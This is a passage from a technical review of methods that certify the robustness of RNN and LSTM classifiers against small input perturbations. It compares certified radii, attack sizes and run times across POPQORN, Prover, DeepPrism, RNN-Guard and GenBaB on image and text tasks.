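To certify a change to a single frame, the verifier sets the perturbation of all other frames to zero, which leaves only one norm term in the formula. The hidden states before the changed frame are then known exactly, so the lines or planes introduce errors only from that frame onwards. More generally, each frame can have its own limit $\varepsilon_k$, which multiplies its norm term.

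In the tanh network, the certified radius is about 0.48 when only $x_1$ changes, compared with a true radius of 0.5. When only $x_2$ changes, the certified radius is about 0.217, which equals the true radius because $x_2$ enters $D$ linearly. A change of 0.2 is within either radius, but lowering both frames by 0.2 makes $D$ about −0.058 and changes the class. Single-frame radii therefore guarantee robustness only against an attacker who alters one frame of a sequence, whichever it is.

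## How close are POPQORN's certified radii to the true ones?

In Ko and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the average successful attack in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 13 to 38 times as large as the average certified radius. The true minimum perturbation lies between the two. The gap widens as sequences get longer, and accumulated relaxation error probably explains much of this. Imperfect attacks also contribute to the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

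### Images cut into frames

Ko and colleagues certified seven vanilla RNNs and five LSTMs that recognise handwritten digits. They cut each 784-pixel image into 4, 7 or 14 frames, so a network receives 196, 112 or 56 pixels at each time step. The networks have 32, 64 or 128 hidden units.

For comparison, the POPQORN paper adapts an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses gradients to search for a small change that alters the answer. The adapted version prioritizes finding any successful change, then tries to shrink it. The size of a change is measured by the largest change to any single frame. The table also includes CLEVER-RNN, which estimates the minimum perturbation without a guarantee. All figures are averages in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

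| Network | Steps | Units | Certified radius | CLEVER-RNN | Attack size | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 4 | 32 | 0.0190 | 0.0831 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Vanilla RNN | 7 | 32 | 0.0131 | 0.0841 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Vanilla RNN | 14 | 32 | 0.0083 | 0.0931 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| Vanilla RNN | 14 | 64 | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 | 38 |
| LSTM | 4 | 32 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 | 13 |
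| LSTM | 7 | 32 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 32 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 | 32 |

If black and white pixels differ by 1, the four-step LSTM's certified radius of 0.0202 is about 5 of 255 grey levels, and the attack size of 0.2546 is about 65. It is therefore an open question whether changing every pixel of a typical digit by 30 levels can change the LSTM's classification.

Results in the $\ell_\infty$ norm can be compared fairly across sequence lengths, because every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$ however many frames the image is cut into. For the vanilla RNNs with 32 units, the certified radius falls by more than half between 4 and 14 frames, while the attack size rises slightly. The $\ell_1$ results show the same pattern once the limit per frame is converted to a limit for the whole image. For 4, 7 and 14 frames, the attack sizes are then 20.6, 20.6 and 22.9,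 and the certified radii are 4.2, 3.1 and 2.0.

So the attacks provide no evidence that networks reading more frames are easier to fool. The lower certified radii could result from looser bounds alone. They could also reflect a real loss of robustness, since each length has its own trained network and the attack might work less well on longer sequences.

With four frames, increasing the vanilla RNN from 32 to 128 units raises its certified radius from 0.0190 to 0.0243 and the attack size from 0.2561 to 0.3537. The certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius and the attack size is an upper bound, so the rise in both suggests that the larger network is more robust.

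### CLEVER-RNN

CLEVER-RNN estimates how quickly the margin between two classes can shrink. For a true class $j$ and a rival $i$, the score is

$$\min\left\{\frac{F_j(X_0) - F_i(X_0)}{\sum_{t=1}^{m} L^{t}_q},\; \varepsilon_0\right\},$$

where $L^t_q$ is the largest $q$-norm of the margin's gradient with respect to frame $t$, over all inputs within $\varepsilon_0$ of the original. If frame $t$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$, it can reduce the margin by at most $\varepsilon L^t_q$. With a margin of 3 and largest gradients of 4 and 6 for two frames, no perturbation below $3/(4+6) = 0.3$ can change the order of the two classes.

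This score would be a valid certificate if it used the true maxima, but CLEVER estimates them from gradients at sampled points, and the sample may miss the steepest places. If the estimates were 2 and 4 in the example, the score would be 0.5, although a change of 0.3 might be enough for an attack.

The $\ell_1$ results contain evidence of such errors. For the vanilla RNN with 14 steps and 64 units, the average score is 2.60, but the average successful attack has size 2.11. If both averages cover the same inputs and target classes, the score must exceed the size of a successful attack for at least one input, so it is not a lower bound there. The average score exceeds the average attack size for five of the 12 networks, all with 7 or 14 steps. POPQORN's certified radius for the 14-step, 64-unit network is only 0.158, but it is a proven lower bound.

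In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the CLEVER-RNN scores are only 30 to 40% of the attack sizes, so Ko and colleagues' description of the two as similar is fair for $\ell_1$ but not for $\ell_\infty$. If the $\ell_\infty$ score for the four-step LSTM with 32 units were equal to the true radius, the certified radius would be 3.8 times too small and the attack 3.3 times too large.

### How relaxation errors build up

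The error at one step widens the range at the next, and because lines fit worse over wider ranges, the error there is larger.

A vanilla RNN with a single tanh unit is enough to show this. Let its pre-activations be

$$y^{(1)} = x^{(1)}, \qquad y^{(k+1)} = \tanh\left(y^{(k)}\right) + x^{(k+1)},$$

with every frame between −0.3 and 0.3. Since tanh is increasing, the largest possible values follow from $v_1 = 0.3$ and $v_{k+1} = \tanh(v_k) + 0.3$.

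Suppose the verifier uses the upper line that meets the tanh curve at the left end of the range and is tangent to it to the right of zero. If $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are its slope and intercept over the range from $-u_k$ to $u_k$, the computed upper bounds are

$$u_1 = 0.3, \qquad u_{k+1} = \alpha_k u_k + \beta_k + 0.3.$$

| Step | True maximum $v_k$ | Computed bound $u_k$ | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
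| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.591 | 0.596 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 1.076 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 1.053 | 1.220 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 1.083 | 1.308 | 0.225 |

The first line covers a range where tanh is almost straight, so it is only 0.004 too high at the upper end. The fifth line is 0.168 too high. Part of this increase is unavoidable because the true range also widens, and the same kind of line would still be 0.123 too high over the true range at step 5. Earlier errors stretched the range and added the remaining 0.045. After step 5, the bound allows a hidden state of 1.008, although tanh never reaches 1.

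As the bounds widen, the proof fails at a smaller $\varepsilon$, so the certified radius can shrink for longer sequences even if the true one stays the same. How fast it shrinks depends on the learned weights. With a recurrent weight of 0.5, each step would at least halve the error carried over from the previous step. Tang (2022) analyzes feed-forward networks in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* and also concludes that the tightness of such bounds can depend heavily on the trained network.

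### How much could better lines recover?

In the one-unit network, the error disappears if the upper line is instead tangent to the curve at the right end of the range. This line lies further above the curve on average, but it touches the curve where the maximum occurs, so the computed bound equals the true maximum at every step. A line that fits the curve closely on average therefore does not always give the best final bound.

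*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a method for feed-forward networks. It uses gradient descent to choose the lines that give the best final bound, and allows different lines for different bounds. On sigmoid networks with 20 units per layer, trained to diagnose faults in electric drives, the average certified radius rose by 39% for 4 layers, 89% for 8 layers and 93% for 12 layers. On MNIST, the gain in $\ell_\infty$ radius for sigmoid networks of the same width was 14% with 5 layers and 27% with 20 layers.

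These gains show that the original lines missed a large part of the provable region, and that the loss tended to grow with depth. An unrolled recurrent network is also deep. Lyu and colleagues write that their method applies in theory to POPQORN, but their experiments cover only feed-forward networks. Better lines also have limits. Tang cites earlier experiments in which relaxing each unit separately, even with the best convex relaxation, did not significantly close the gap to the exact answer.

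*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence for recurrent networks by comparing POPQORN with a new verifier on the same networks. The comparison changes one frame at a time and takes the smallest radius among the frames of each input. The paper names a dataset of pen strokes but describes 28-by-28-pixel images, so the networks probably read pieces of images. If the new verifier is sound, POPQORN's radius is below the true one wherever the new verifier certifies a larger radius.

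For a vanilla RNN with two steps and 32 units, the average certified radius was 0.0084 with POPQORN and 0.0157 with the other verifier. For an LSTM with 32 units and only one time step, it was 0.0152 with POPQORN and 0.0187 with the other verifier. Error can't accumulate across steps in a one-step network, so POPQORN's bounds within a single update must make its average radius at least 19% smaller than the true average. For the seven-step LSTM, the two verifiers' radii are nearly equal, at 0.0054 and 0.0056, but both may be far below the true radius.

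Du and colleagues found smaller certified radii for LSTMs than for vanilla RNNs on their text data, and they suspect the reason is that each LSTM step amplifies the approximation error of the gate products. Ko and colleagues' MNIST results don't show this effect. With 32 units, the LSTMs have slightly larger certified radii than the vanilla RNNs at all three lengths, and the ratio of attack size to certified radius is no higher.

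Du and colleagues also conclude that networks with fewer steps are more robust. Their LSTM radii fit this, but their vanilla RNN radii do not. For vanilla RNNs with 32 units, their verifier certifies radii of 0.0157 for two steps, 0.0222 for four, 0.0037 for seven and 0.0270 for fourteen. Differences between individually trained networks can evidently outweigh the effect of the number of steps.

### Does a small radius identify a sensitive frame?

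In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues certified LSTMs that read digits as sequences of pen movements. Each frame records how far the pen moved from the previous point. They computed an $\ell_2$ radius for each frame, holding the other frames fixed, and called the frames with the smallest radii "sensitive strokes".

In a "1" that Ko and colleagues discuss, the starting point has a fairly large radius, and later points tend to have larger radii than earlier ones. They explain that a point's position affects only the points after it, so a late change alters less of the digit's shape. In a "4", two points have small radii, one near the end of the first stroke and one near the start of the second, and they argue that these points matter more to the overall shape. They interpret small radii for words in questions similarly.

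However, relaxation error alone could also make the certified radii larger for later frames, because a change to the last frame passes through only one relaxed update, while a change to the first frame passes through all of them. In the two-frame tanh network of the previous section, only the first frame's certified radius was smaller than the true one. The general rise in certified radius towards the end of the "1" is therefore weak evidence that late movements matter less.

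The other observations are harder to explain this way. The starting point passes through the most updates and still has a large radius. The two small radii in the "4" are also local, while the number of updates changes by only one from frame to frame. These findings probably reflect the network's behaviour to some extent, but the quality of the bounds also varies with the values of the hidden units, and two digits are a small sample.

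An independent measure of sensitivity could help separate the two explanations. CLEVER-RNN already estimates the largest gradient for each frame without using bounding lines or planes. If frames with small certified radii also have large gradients, or if attacks on those frames alone succeed with smaller changes, the network itself is probably sensitive there.

### Run times

Ko and colleagues needed about 4 hours to certify 1,000 samples for LSTMs with 4 frames, and a day for those with 14 frames, on a server with 16 Tesla K80 graphics processors. That is about 4 minutes per sample on one processor for 4 frames and 23 minutes for 14.

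The time rises about sixfold as the number of frames rises by a factor of 3.5. This is faster than the number of gate products, which grows linearly, but slower than the number of backward substitutions, which grows roughly quadratically.

Searching for bounding planes takes up most of POPQORN's running time on LSTMs. Du and colleagues timed POPQORN at 0.64 minutes for a vanilla RNN with seven steps and 32 units, and at 1,523 minutes (about 25 hours) for an LSTM of the same size on the same server. Their verifier, which calculates the planes from formulas instead of searching for them, took 91 minutes for the LSTM. It was slower than POPQORN for the vanilla RNN, which needs no planes, taking 4 minutes.

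## How did later verifiers tighten the bounds on LSTM gates?

On an LSTM, POPQORN spends most of its time searching for bounding planes, and its certified radii are often smaller than necessary. Later verifiers calculate the planes faster, choose them for their effect on the final margin, or split a hard proof into easier ones.

Progress is easiest to see on an LSTM with 32 hidden units that reads each MNIST digit in seven frames. Shi, Jin and colleagues tested 100 images on this network in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), letting every pixel change by up to 0.01. Prover, a verifier from 2020, certified 63 of the images, and their new verifier, GenBaB, certified 84. An attack changed the network's answer for 2 images, which leaves 14 that GenBaB could not decide.

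### Zonotopes

Cert-RNN, the verifier that Du and colleagues compared with POPQORN, does not work backwards from the output. It carries a set of possible values forwards from the input, in the form of a zonotope:

$$c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_r g_r, \qquad -1 \le \xi_i \le 1.$$

This is a hybrid zonotope without the binary variables or equations. The highest value of any coordinate is its centre plus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so ranges are quick to compute. As with star sets, multiplying by a weight matrix adds no error, and quantities that depend on the same $\xi_i$ stay linked, so opposite effects can cancel.

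A nonlinear function adds one new variable. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, describe how Cert-RNN treats tanh. It draws two parallel lines around the curve, with the slope of the chord between the ends of the range. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the lines are $0.762x \pm 0.082$, so the zonotope replaces $\tanh(x)$ by

$$0.762x + 0.082\,\xi_{\text{new}}.$$

In the toy classifier with one tanh unit, the margin $\tanh(x) - 0.5x + 0.5$ then becomes $0.5 + 0.262x + 0.082\,\xi_{\text{new}}$, which is at least 0.156. The flatter lines used earlier gave a lower bound of 0.078, and the true minimum is about 0.23.

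To bound a gate product, Cert-RNN uses two parallel planes and again adds one new variable. The planes $0.5z \pm 0.231$, which enclose $\sigma(v)\,z$ when both variables lie between −1 and 1, have this form. For other ranges of $v$ and $z$, Cert-RNN replaces POPQORN's slow search with formulas that Du and colleagues derived case by case. But its planes must be parallel, whereas POPQORN can tilt each one separately.

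### Planes from sample points

Ryou and colleagues keep backsubstitution and change how the verifier finds the planes. To find a lower plane for a gate product $f(v,z)$, their verifier, Prover, proceeds as follows:

1. It picks 100 random points in the rectangle of possible $(v,z)$.
2. It finds the plane with the smallest total gap to the surface at these points, on the condition that the plane is not above the surface at any of them. This is a linear program with only three unknowns, the two slopes and the intercept.
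3. It calculates the largest amount by which the plane rises above the surface anywhere in the rectangle, and lowers the plane by that amount.

The plane from step 2 may be invalid between the sample points. Step 3 repairs it exactly by checking the corners and stationary points as described earlier.

Suppose Prover looked for an upper plane for $\sigma(v)\,z$ on the square from −1 to 1 and sampled only the four corners. The surface has height 0.731 at $(1,1)$, 0.269 at $(-1,1)$, −0.269 at $(-1,-1)$ and −0.731 at $(1,-1)$. One solution of the linear program is the plane through the first three of these points,

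$$0.231v + 0.269z + 0.231.$$

Along the edge $z = 1$, the sigmoid curve rises above this plane by up to 0.007. Prover would therefore raise the intercept to 0.238, making the plane valid on the whole square. Ryou and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the repaired plane approaches the one that encloses the smallest possible volume as the number of sample points grows. POPQORN's gradient descent has no such guarantee.

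### Why the tightest plane can be the wrong one

Like the lines for tanh, a plane that fits closely on average may still give a poor bound on the output. Let the two inputs of the gate product above depend on a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, with $v = x$ and $z = -x$. A rival class has the score $\sigma(v)\,z$, and the true class has a constant score of 0.3. The product never exceeds 0.269, so the classifier is robust. Three valid upper planes give very different results:

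| Upper plane | Average height over the square | Bound on the rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5z + 0.231$ | 0.231 | 0.73 |
| $0.197v + 0.303z + 0.231$ | 0.231 | 0.34 |
| $0.231v + 0.269z + 0.238$ | 0.238 | 0.28 |

No valid plane has an average height below 0.231, and no plane with that average height gives a bound below 0.34. Only the third plane, which is slightly looser on average, proves robustness.

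The average weights all parts of the square equally, but the input can reach only one diagonal. The rival's score is highest at the corner where $v = -1$ and $z = 1$, so the plane needs to be low there and can be higher elsewhere. In a full network, the layers before a gate determine which parts of its rectangle the input can reach. The layers after it determine whether the slopes of its plane cancel those of other planes or add to them. A search that handles one gate at a time can't take either effect into account.

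Prover therefore keeps several planes for each gate and decides between them at the end. It divides the rectangle into two triangles along one diagonal and into two more along the other. For each triangle it finds a plane that lies close to the surface there but is valid on the whole rectangle. Together with the original plane, this gives five candidates $P_0, \dots, P_4$, which Prover combines into

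$$\lambda_0 P_0 + \lambda_1 P_1 + \dots + \lambda_4 P_4, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \lambda_0 + \dots + \lambda_4 = 1.$$

If all five planes lie below the surface, any such weighted average also lies below it. The weights can therefore change freely without making the proof unsound.

Gradient descent then chooses the weights for all gates together. In each round, Prover uses backsubstitution to compute a lower bound on the margin between the true class and one rival class, then adjusts the weights to raise that bound. It stops when the bound becomes positive or after 100 rounds, and repeats the procedure for every other rival class.

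Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with an LSTM cell that reads one number between −1.2 and 1.2 and has two outputs, one for each class. With the tightest plane for every gate, the lower bound on the margin is −0.11, so the proof fails. After gradient descent has chosen the weights, the bound is 0.01 and the proof succeeds. For the weights stated in the paper, the true minimum is about 0.10. (The printed calculation does not quite fit those weights. It gives 0.62 as the upper limit of a cell state that reaches 0.77, so the two bounds are best read as an illustration.)

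### Prover's results on images

Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on a seven-frame LSTM with 32 hidden units. Because POPQORN is slow, they used only ten images. They let one frame change at a time and searched for the largest certified radius. Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN for every frame, whether it used a single plane or the learned mix of five.

For changes to the first frame, which pass through all seven steps, the average time per image was 65 seconds with single planes and 348 seconds with mixed planes, compared with 2,160 seconds for POPQORN. Mixing is slower because it repeats the backsubstitution in every round, but it is still about six times faster than POPQORN.

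In a second test, every frame could change by up to 0.01 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Ryou and colleagues used the first 100 correctly classified images for each network. In networks with several layers, each LSTM reads the hidden states of the one below it.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, mixed planes | Time, mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
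| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

The number of frames matters most. Going from four frames to seven lowers the certified share from 91% to 63%, which Ryou and colleagues attribute to error accumulating from frame to frame. Certification time grows roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units, but the certified share does not fall in wider networks.

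Mixing planes helps little in networks with one layer and four frames, but a great deal in deeper ones. As the number of layers rises from one to three, the certified share falls from 89% to 65% with single planes but rises slightly with mixed planes. Ryou and colleagues suspect that a deeper network gives gradient descent more weights to adjust and so more ways to find a proof. The benefit also grows with the size of the perturbation. For the two-layer network and a perturbation limit of 0.013, the verifier certified 39% of the images with single planes and 89% with mixed planes.

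### Changes to every frame at once

Zhang and colleagues built RNN-Guard to defend against attackers who change several frames of a sequence. It introduced a tighter kind of zonotope and a training method based on it. Ko and colleagues' radii for MNIST images had already allowed every frame to change, and so had the second test of Prover. Zhang and colleagues call RNN-Guard the first certified defence against such attacks because, they say, earlier work changed only one frame at a time, but that is true of only some earlier experiments.

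In the tanh example, an ordinary zonotope includes values that tanh cannot take. The expression $0.762x + 0.082\,\xi_{\text{new}}$ can reach 0.844, although $\tanh(x)$ never exceeds 0.762 for $x$ between −1 and 1. A box from −0.762 to 0.762 excludes these values but does not record how $\tanh(x)$ depends on $x$.

RNN-Guard keeps both the zonotope and the box, in a combination called an InterZono. The zonotope preserves the links between quantities. To find a quantity's range, the verifier calculates one range from the zonotope and one from the box, then takes their intersection. The next pair of lines or planes then covers a narrower range. For a gate product $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, the box is also easy to calculate, because the product always increases with $z$, so its extreme values lie at the corners of the rectangle.

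Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping the box increases the computation by at most a constant factor. In their tests, which used text, the box raised the certified share for one LSTM from 6.8% to 14.8%, with almost no change in running time. The gains for GRUs were small, which they attribute to GRUs having fewer nonlinear functions than LSTMs, and so fewer places where tighter ranges can help.

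The training method uses the same bounds. For each training example, the verifier computes the set of possible outputs and finds the one with the highest loss. Training then reduces a combination of this worst-case loss and the ordinary loss. Training changes the network as well as the bounds, so the results can't be compared directly with those for a better verifier on an unchanged network.

### Volume and surface area

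DeepPrism, the verifier of Lin and colleagues, returns to choosing a single plane but uses a different measure of tightness. The upper and lower planes, along with vertical sides through the rectangle's four edges, enclose a solid that Lin and colleagues call a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the vertical distance between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of this distance and a stand-in for the surface area. The stand-in adds up how far each plane's height at the four corners differs from its height at the centre.

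The second term favours flatter planes. For a plane $\alpha v + \beta z + \gamma$ over a rectangle that extends $r_v$ and $r_z$ to either side of its centre, the sum over the corners is

$$4\max\left(|\alpha|\,r_v,\; |\beta|\,r_z\right).$$

Lin and colleagues tried weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.001 and chose the one with the best average margin, giving the distance a weight of 0.674 and the area term a weight of 0.326.

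The DeepPrism paper argues that Prover loses precision because it chooses the upper and lower planes independently, while DeepPrism chooses them together. However, every term in DeepPrism's objective splits into a part for the upper plane and a part for the lower plane, and no constraint connects the two. Solving for both planes at once therefore gives the same result as solving for each separately.

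The gain must have another source, possibly the preference for flatter planes. In the example with $v = x$ and $z = -x$, many planes tie for the smallest volume, and their bounds on the rival's score differ widely. Even a small weight on the area term would favour the plane with a bound of 0.34 over the one with 0.73. The gain may also come from measuring the distance at the exact centre, as DeepPrism does. Prover's sum over random points is equivalent to measuring it at their average position, which is usually slightly off centre.

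Whatever its source, the gain with single planes is large. The table shows how many of 100 MNIST images Lin and colleagues certified for each network, with a limit of 0.012 for every frame.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
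| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took between 1.8 and 6.2 seconds per image, slightly longer than Prover with single planes. RNN-Guard took about four times as long as Prover and certified fewer images on every network.

The table leaves out Prover's stronger version, which learns a mix of planes. When Lin and colleagues let both verifiers mix several planes, the difference became small. DeepPrism still certified slightly more images but needed more time. They attribute the small difference to gradient descent diluting the effect of the individual planes. This fits the gate example above, in which the best plane depends on the rest of the network.

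They also tested other ways to divide the rectangle. With a limit of 0.017 on the network with two layers and four frames, planes from four triangles certified 45 images in about 20 seconds each, while planes from 16 small rectangles certified 76 in about 38 seconds each. On the network with one layer and the same number of frames and units, each division certified 38 images. Extra candidates seem to help mainly in deeper networks, as in Ryou and colleagues' tests.

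### Splitting a range in two

A verifier can also reduce the error by dividing the problem into cases and proving robustness in each. For $x$ between −1 and 1, Cert-RNN's parallel lines around $\tanh(x)$ are 0.163 apart. If the verifier treats negative and positive $x$ separately, the curve bends in only one direction in each case, and lines of the same slope need to be only 0.082 apart. For a ReLU, splitting at zero removes the error completely.

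Lin and Hong add such splits to POPQORN. Each split doubles the number of cases, so they use only a few. They rank the hidden units at every time step with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to a score. Among the units whose range includes zero, they keep the five with the largest contributions. They split these in order of time, since an early split narrows the ranges at all later steps and so helps more than a late one. The search stops after at most 31 splits.

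Most of the tests used vanilla RNNs. In one series, networks with 64 tanh units read images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, as sequences of different lengths. As the perturbation grew, POPQORN's bounds failed on all 50 images. At the point of failure, splitting recovered the proof for 30 images at 8 steps, 15 at 12 steps, 11 at 24 steps and 4 at 32 steps. A fixed number of splits removes less of the error when the sequence is longer.

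For LSTMs, Lin and Hong do not always split at zero. The sigmoid and tanh curves bend smoothly, so the best place depends on the range. They choose the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. The results for MNIST networks with 32 hidden units, again on 50 images each, were:

| Time steps | POPQORN's bounds failed | Recovered by splitting |
|---|---|---|
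| 1 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 4 | 50 | 18 |
| 7 | 50 | 8 |

Lin and Hong raised the $\ell_2$ limit in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed, then tried to prove the same limit with splits. An image counts as recovered if this second attempt succeeds, so it has gained at least one step of 0.001, which may be a small improvement. They give no running times for the LSTMs. On vanilla RNNs, splitting always took longer than POPQORN alone, and tanh networks were slower than ReLU networks because the verifier has to redraw the lines in every case. POPQORN is the only baseline, so the experiments don't show how much splitting would add to the better planes of Prover or DeepPrism.

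### Branch-and-bound for gates

GenBaB turns splitting into a full search, known as branch-and-bound. If the first set of bounds fails, it splits one range, recomputes the bounds for both cases, and repeats this on the unproved cases until none remain or time runs out. Branch-and-bound had already worked well for ReLU networks, and Shi and colleagues extend it to other nonlinear functions, including the products in LSTMs. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, a general verifier that won the international competition for neural network verification in 2023 and 2024.

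In the gate example with the constant score of 0.3, splitting the range of $v$ once, at zero, is enough. Where $v$ is negative, the plane $0.231v + 0.269z + 0.231$ is valid without any correction. It has the smallest possible average height over that half and limits the rival's score to 0.269. Where $v$ is positive, $x$ is positive too, so $z = -x$ is negative and the product cannot exceed zero. This second case requires the verifier to use the condition $v \ge 0$ itself, not just the narrower rectangle. GenBaB includes such conditions in its bounds by adding terms weighted by Lagrange multipliers.

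In an LSTM, one quantity can enter several nonlinear functions, as the cell state does with the output gate and the next forget gate. GenBaB therefore splits the range of a quantity rather than that of a function, so splitting the cell state tightens the bounds on both functions at once. It chooses the split point that minimises the total gap remaining in all the affected functions. It computes these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table, which takes 761 seconds for an LSTM and is done once per network.

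GenBaB must also choose which quantity to split. Recomputing all the bounds for every candidate would take too long, so it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. During the first attempt at a proof, it stores upper and lower bounds on each quantity as linear functions of the input. To evaluate a split, it recalculates the bounds only for the functions directly after the quantity, then inserts the stored bounds rather than working back through all the earlier steps. Lin and Hong's SHAP ranking instead measures how strongly a unit affects the class score, but a unit with a large effect may already have tight bounds.

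The next table shows how many inputs the verifiers certified, with a limit of 300 seconds per input. The last column counts the inputs on which an attack failed, which is the most any sound verifier could certify.

| LSTM | Limit | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
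| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The low CIFAR-10 numbers, around a fifth, are shares of only the images left after Shi and colleagues removed those that a basic verifier could already certify and those on which the attack succeeded. They had also trained these networks on adversarial examples, since networks without such training are usually too fragile to certify at useful limits.

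On MNIST, α,β-CROWN certified 19 more images than Prover before any splitting, and splitting added only 2 more. The version without splitting also uses gradient descent to adjust its bounding functions for the best final result, as *Fastened CROWN* did for feed-forward networks. Shi and colleagues point out that it beats Prover even though Prover has planes designed specifically for LSTM gates.

It is unclear whether GenBaB or DeepPrism is now the stronger verifier for LSTMs. Lin and colleagues call Prover the state of the art and compare DeepPrism only with Prover and RNN-Guard, although Shi and colleagues had already reported better results with GenBaB than with Prover. For an LSTM with seven frames and 32 units, DeepPrism with mixed planes certified up to 92 images at a limit of 0.008 and up to 71 at 0.011. GenBaB certified 84 at 0.01, which is between these figures, but the two teams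 may have trained their networks and chosen their test images differently. Both teams have published their code, so someone could run the two verifiers on the same network. The methods could also be combined, since Shi and colleagues note that their branch-and-bound search can use tighter relaxations.

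## What do the certificates guarantee about text?

An LSTM that classifies text reads each word as a vector, called its embedding, so a certificate can cover changes to the vectors or to the words. POPQORN and the later verifiers for LSTM gates let the vectors move a short distance in any direction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) instead lets an attacker replace words with others from a fixed list. An attacker who can only type text can't choose arbitrary vectors, so a guarantee about vectors helps against them only if it covers the vectors of other words.

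### A ball around one word

Ko and colleagues trained LSTMs to classify questions by answer type. For each word in a question, POPQORN computed an $\ell_2$ radius within which that word's vector can move without changing the predicted class, provided the other words stay fixed. The network assigns the first question below to the class "entity" and the second to "location".

| Position | First question | Radius | Second question | Radius |
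|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What | 0.34 | What | 0.47 |
| 2 | is | 0.50 | is | 0.75 |
| 3 | the | 0.53 | the | 0.95 |
| 4 | name | 0.27 | fourth | 0.67 |
| 5 | of | 0.39 | highest | 0.48 |
| 6 | Roy | 0.19 | mountain | 0.55 |
| 7 | Roger | 0.32 | in | 1.19 |
| 8 | 's | 1.02 | the | 1.11 |
| 9 | dog | 0.67 | world | 0.85 |
| 10 | ? | 0.93 | ? | 0.91 |

The radii alone do not show whether any of these balls contains another word. If the nearest word to "Roy" is 0.5 away, the radius of 0.19 covers no substitution. This can easily happen in a space with many dimensions, because small differences add up. Two 100-dimensional vectors that differ by 0.05 in every coordinate are $0.05 \cdot \sqrt{100} = 0.5$ apart, which exceeds seven of the 20 radii in the table.

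These single-word radii do not combine into a guarantee for several words, just as the single-frame radii of the two-frame tanh network did not. If an attacker replaces both "name" and "dog", the guarantee does not apply, even if each new vector lies within the certified ball for its word.

### Small radii and important words

Ko and colleagues underline the three words with the smallest radii in each question, including "name" in the first and "mountain" in the second. They find the results consistent with human judgement and suggest that POPQORN could help distinguish important words from unimportant ones.

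Other radii in the table fit this interpretation less well. In the first question, "dog" seems to determine the type of answer, since replacing it with "wife" would make the answer a person. Yet "dog" has the third-largest radius. "Roy" has the smallest, although naming a different owner would not change the type of answer.

A word's position in the sentence may explain part of the pattern. The average radius rises from 0.41 in the first half of the first question to 0.63 in the second half, and from 0.66 to 0.92 in the second question. The word "the" occurs twice in the second question, with a radius of 0.95 near the start and 1.11 near the end. As with pen strokes, early words could have smaller radii simply because their bounds are looser.

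The distances between words matter too. A radius of 0.5 protects a word poorly if a plausible replacement lies 0.6 away. A word may be well protected even with a radius of 0.2 if every replacement lies far outside the region where the class changes. Dividing each radius by the distance to the nearest plausible replacement would at least put the words on a common scale.

Du and colleagues also treat the word with the smallest certified radius as the most sensitive one, so the same doubts apply to Cert-RNN's text results. They also propose comparing defences by the size of the certified region, but a defence can enlarge that region just by making the network easier to bound. Attack results are needed to tell whether the network has also become harder to fool.

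### All word vectors at once

Lin and colleagues tested DeepPrism on an LSTM that classifies Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. The certificates cover simultaneous changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate of every word vector, whereas each of POPQORN's radii covers changes to a single word. The table gives the percentage of reviews certified.

| $\varepsilon$ | Prover, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, planes from 16 rectangles |
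|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77 | 84 | 95 |
| 0.07 | 48 | 59 | 88 |
| 0.09 | 27 | 28 | 69 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 16 | 54 |
| 0.13 | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

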